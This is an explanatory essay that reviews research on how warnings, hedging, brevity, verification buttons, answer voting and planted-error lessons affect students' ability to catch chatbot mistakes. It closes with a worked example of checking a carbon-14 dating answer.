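Every answer carried the same warning, so it couldn't show participants which answers were wrong. They had to work that out from what they already knew or from how absurd a claim sounded, and the warning presumably made them try harder. Asked why they had judged answers false, 71% mentioned claims they couldn't verify and 58% mentioned a lack of common sense. Nahar and colleagues point out that motivation doesn't help readers who lack the ability or knowledge to spot an error. A beginner would probably gain less from the warning than these participants did.

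In a German experiment published in 2026, a disclaimer had no significant effect on trust. The researchers showed 508 adults a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and told some of them that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its information might suffer. Those participants rated the chatbot about as trustworthy, and its information about as credible, as the others did. Many people may have overlooked the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about what the researchers had told them about the sources. But leaving those people out did not change the result.

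These two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The sunscreen information in the German experiment was correct, and the American warning didn't change ratings of correct answers either. The German result is mildly good news, because the disclaimer barely reduced trust in a correct answer, but it can't show whether the disclaimer would have helped anyone notice an error.

The American experiment probably overstates how much a warning helps students doing homework. Participants had to rate the accuracy of every answer, so they had a reason to think about it. A student who sees the same notice every day and only wants to finish an exercise has much less reason to think about accuracy.

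### Doubt in every answer

A chatbot can also say in its answer that it is unsure. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, although the effect depended on the wording. Li and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty in science and technology lessons. Learners adopted fewer of its incorrect responses, but the effects on what they learned were mixed.

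One reason may be that students can't use doubt to tell which answers are wrong if it applies to every answer, just as they can't use fluency if every answer is fluent. If a student gets 20 answers, 2 of which are wrong, and responds to the doubt by ignoring 10 of them at random, the student will on average believe 1 wrong answer and 9 right ones. This halves the number of false beliefs, but it also halves the useful help, and 10% of what the student believes is still false.

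Yazan and colleagues found that general suspicion protected people from a chatbot's errors but also led them to miss questions it had answered correctly. They gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right about half of them. After each question, participants rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, a difficulty rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of answering correctly. When it was right, the same increase was associated with about a fifth of the odds. (These figures convert the coefficients of 0.91 and −1.55 in the researchers' statistical models.)

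In practice, students can make more errors by ignoring correct suggestions than by following incorrect ones. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students taking quizzes with ChatGPT, found that students ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly in 14.6% of cases, and followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in 4.1%.

Constant doubt can still help students if it sends them to a textbook, where they can check which answers are wrong. It does harm if they stop using the chatbot and use nothing instead. Li and colleagues therefore recommend making the signal more credible and keeping learners engaged when they turn away from the chatbot. An obvious candidate for a more credible signal is wording that matches the model's internal confidence, which helped readers in Steyvers' study.

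### Shorter answers

The same experiment included a chatbot that wrote less. Learners got better at detecting errors that involved logical fallacies, but they did not consult other resources more often.

Brevity may help students catch errors mainly by making the reasoning easier to inspect. For example, a student might read that a square has four equal sides, this shape has four equal sides, and so this shape is a square. In one sentence, the gap is fairly easy to see, since a rhombus also has four equal sides. It is easier to miss when the argument is spread over several paragraphs with examples and encouragement. A shorter answer doesn't help a reader catch a false date if they don't already know the right one.

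Shortening should remove repetition and padding but keep the steps, because a bare "Yes, it's a square" gives students no reasoning to inspect. The evidence is also weaker than a fully randomised trial would provide, because Li and colleagues used a quasi-experimental design.

### A button for checking

Warnings and hedges leave students to check answers themselves. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar instead built a check into the chatbot. The 477 participants were told they were helping to test a new health assistant, and each sent it one prompt from a prepared set. The assistant made false claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People who got a more conversational version found these claims more credible.

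The researchers also varied how participants could check the answers. Some had no way to check, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them could choose whether to click it, and the rest had to before going on. According to McVerry, the icon alone was not enough, and trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

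The people who chose to click may have differed from the others from the start. Suppose participants rate the assistant from 1 to 7 and the button has no effect at all. If sceptics who would have given it 3 anyway click the button, and trusting people who would have given it 5 don't, the average rating will be 2 points lower among those who clicked. A fairer method compares everyone who had the optional button with everyone who had no means of checking, since the researchers assigned these groups at random. If the button affects only those who click it,

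$$\text{effect of clicking} = \frac{\text{average rating with button} - \text{average rating without}}{\text{share who click}}$$

If the average rating is 0.5 points lower in the group with the button and half of that group click it, clicking lowers ratings by an average of 1 point among those who click. The compulsory button also avoids the problem, because everyone clicks it, however trusting they are.

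People who check answers seem to differ from those who don't. *Coordination Regimes in Student–GenAI Interaction* reports that high achievers tended to delegate work to the AI and then verify it, while low achievers delegated and then retreated. Of the 199 people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. An optional button may therefore mainly reach students who would have checked anyway. A compulsory one reaches everyone, but it takes time on every answer, and students may learn to click without reading.

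All of the health assistant's answers were false, so any loss of trust was an improvement. The experiment can't show whether people who click a button for true answers still trust them afterward. A tutor would need students to lose trust in false answers while keeping it in true ones.

### Voting before students see the answer

Developers can try to remove errors before a student reads them. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari had a December 2022 version of ChatGPT write worked solutions to textbook problems, for use as hints. About a third were wrong. They then generated ten solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, breaking ties at random.

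| Subject | Wrong with one solution | Wrong after voting |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

Voting works when a model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If a model answers a problem correctly 70% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, a vote among ten attempts is right about 90% of the time. If it answers correctly only 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, the vote is right about 27% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. When the wrong answers differ from one another, a right answer given 40% of the time will still usually win the vote.

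The errors that remain after a vote are therefore mostly those the model repeats, which semantic entropy also misses. The statistics problems were about independent and mutually exclusive events, which beginners easily confuse, and the model may have confused them too. There were only 24 of these problems, though, so 13% is about three problems.

Voting requires ten solutions instead of one, which is practical for a fixed set of exercises but slows down a live conversation. Checking by hand took Pardos and Bhandari an average of 38 seconds per hint, which is also practical for exercises that hundreds of students will use. Comparing each final answer with the textbook's would have been quicker and caught every hint they rejected, since all of those had a wrong final answer as well as wrong working. The model is very old and current ones make far fewer mistakes in school algebra, but voting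 can still fail with any model that repeats an error.

### Lessons with planted errors

A teacher can also use errors as teaching material. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 115 learners aged about 8 to 18 built and tested their own chatbots. The researchers added what they call "controlled hallucination". Whenever a learner sent a message, a second model graded the chatbot's instructions for clarity, specific limits and coherence. If any grade was low, the program made the reply materially wrong but kept it fluent. The learners could not turn this off, and nothing on the screen showed it was happening. The false replies stopped when the instructions improved.

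In surveys, the middle and high school students rated themselves as more aware of hallucinations and more confident in building trustworthy chatbots after the workshops than before. But students who have just attended lessons on hallucination are likely to say they understand it better. The surveys did not test whether they could find an error in a new answer.

Students may also wrongly conclude from this design that a well-written prompt guarantees a true answer, because vague instructions led to errors and clear ones ended them. Models give wrong answers to even clear questions, such as a request for someone's date of birth.

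Students can know that a chatbot gives wrong answers and still call it trustworthy. Of 34 chatbots that middle schoolers built for hobbies, 10 were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student called two chatbots, one of them designed to be wrong, "pretty trustworthy" because both did what they were meant to do. Elementary and middle school students also set their chatbots to sound more confident than high school students did. A lesson on errors may first need to explain that a reliable program can consistently produce false statements.

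Better evidence on behaviour comes from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school, described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026). Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and fail, and practised judging and improving answers. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the model needed.

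| | With workshop (76 pupils) | Without workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The pupils who attended the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly higher scores. However, the timetable determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The researchers excluded 27 pupils who attended but missed the test. The workshop didn't teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, so the results mostly concern answers that were too general or incomplete. Two days is too short to show a lasting habit.

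Planted errors suit programming lessons, where students can run the code. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes a tutor called AlgoGPT. In one mode, the student gives instructions in plain language, AlgoGPT deliberately writes code with subtle mistakes or missing logic, and the student has to review it.

Students may believe the planted errors they miss. At the 15% detection rate that Stevens Institute of Technology reports from the statistics lesson, they would miss most of them, so a teacher needs to reveal every one before the lesson ends. Including correct answers also makes sense, because otherwise students can succeed by rejecting everything, and the teacher can't tell whether they have learned to find errors or only to be suspicious.

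### Checking one homework answer

A student working alone can combine several checks. Suppose the student's homework is to find the age of a bone that contains 30% as much carbon-14 as living tissue. Half of any amount of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, decays in about 5,730 years. A chatbot replies that losing 50% takes 5,730 years, so losing 70% takes 5,730 × 70/50 = 8,022 years, and it cites a web page for the figure of 5,730. This reply is invented to keep the arithmetic short, and a current model would seldom make this mistake.

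The student should attempt the question, at least roughly, before reading the reply. For a bone with 30% of its carbon-14 left, a rough attempt could start from the fact that 50% is left after 5,730 years and 25% after 11,460. Since 30% is much closer to 25%, the bone should be nearer 11,460 years old. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists deciding before seeing the AI's answer among the tested remedies for overreliance, but describes the results for such remedies as complex. The case for attempting the question first therefore rests partly on reasoning that an attempt gives the student something to compare with the reply, and practice they would lose by copying.

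Students are better off not showing their attempt to the chatbot yet, because it may confirm a mistake. *Beyond Correctness* notes that this is hard for students to detect.

Next, the student compares the methods as well as the numbers. The chatbot's 8,022 is nearer the lower figure, which conflicts with the estimate. The chatbot's method also assumes that the same amount decays every year, whereas the student's estimate assumes that the same share does. Comparing methods can reveal problems even when the numbers look plausible. In the Munich statistics exam, Herklotz and colleagues found 14 cases of confusion on a chi-squared task, where students received an explanation of a formula other than the one in the exercise. The researchers counted errors but did not test ways of catching them, so the benefit of comparing methods is again an inference.

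The third check is to recompute by another route. Putting the chatbot's answer back into the law of decay gives

$$\text{share left} = 0.5^{\,8022/5730} = 0.5^{1.4} \approx 0.38$$

A bone of that age would have 38% of its carbon-14 left instead of 30%, so the answer is wrong. Solving the equation for a share of 0.30 gives

$$t = 5730 \times \frac{\ln(1/0.30)}{\ln 2} \approx 9{,}950 \text{ years}$$

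This check needs only mathematics to support it, provided the student knows the right law. A student who doesn't can test the chatbot's method on a case with a known answer. The method would leave no carbon-14 after 11,460 years, but that is two half-lives, so 25% should remain.

The calculation can't show whether 5,730 is right, so the student also has to check the cited page for the figure. Some pages give 5,568 years, an older value that laboratories still use by convention when reporting radiocarbon ages. With that value, the bone's calculated age would be about 9,670 years, so the student should use the value the course specifies.

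Experimental evidence that opening sources helps is mixed. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites research in which sources discouraged people from accepting wrong suggestions, while explanations raised trust in both right and wrong ones. But in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate. That experiment was an unusually hard test of web searching, because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict and took the wrong answer options from misleading search results. It also barely tested cited sources, since only 1% of the ordinary websites people visited came from the chatbot's links.

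One of those questions asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. A source may well confirm that mosquitoes kill huge numbers of people, but the question asked about one individual animal. A student therefore has to check that the source shows the answer meets every condition in the question.

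The student should consult a second model last, asking it the original question in a new conversation without mentioning the first answer. Models often share errors, so agreement between them is only weak support for an answer. Consistent with this, Yazan and colleagues found that consulting other AI sources was associated with higher accuracy when the first chatbot was right, but found no significant association when it was wrong. Participants chose whether to consult another source, so the result doesn't prove that doing so improved accuracy.

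Relying on AI to check answers may also weaken a student's own judgement. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake over a month and discussed them with an AI system. Their accuracy was 21% higher with its help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. Judging news differs from solving homework problems, but this decline is a reason for students to check an answer themselves before asking a second model.

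No student will do all this for every answer, and it would often be a waste of time. If e is the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal it, L the time an undetected error would cost and c the time the check takes, checking saves time on average when

$$e \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an undetected error wastes 30 minutes. If 10% of answers contain an error, the check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 minutes, slightly more than it takes. If 2% do, it saves about half a minute and isn't worth doing. A student can't know the error rate for a single answer, but errors are more likely in references and obscure facts than in standard textbook material. An error also does more harm in a definition or formula that the next month's lessons will build on, so those are worth checking even when the chatbot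 is usually right.
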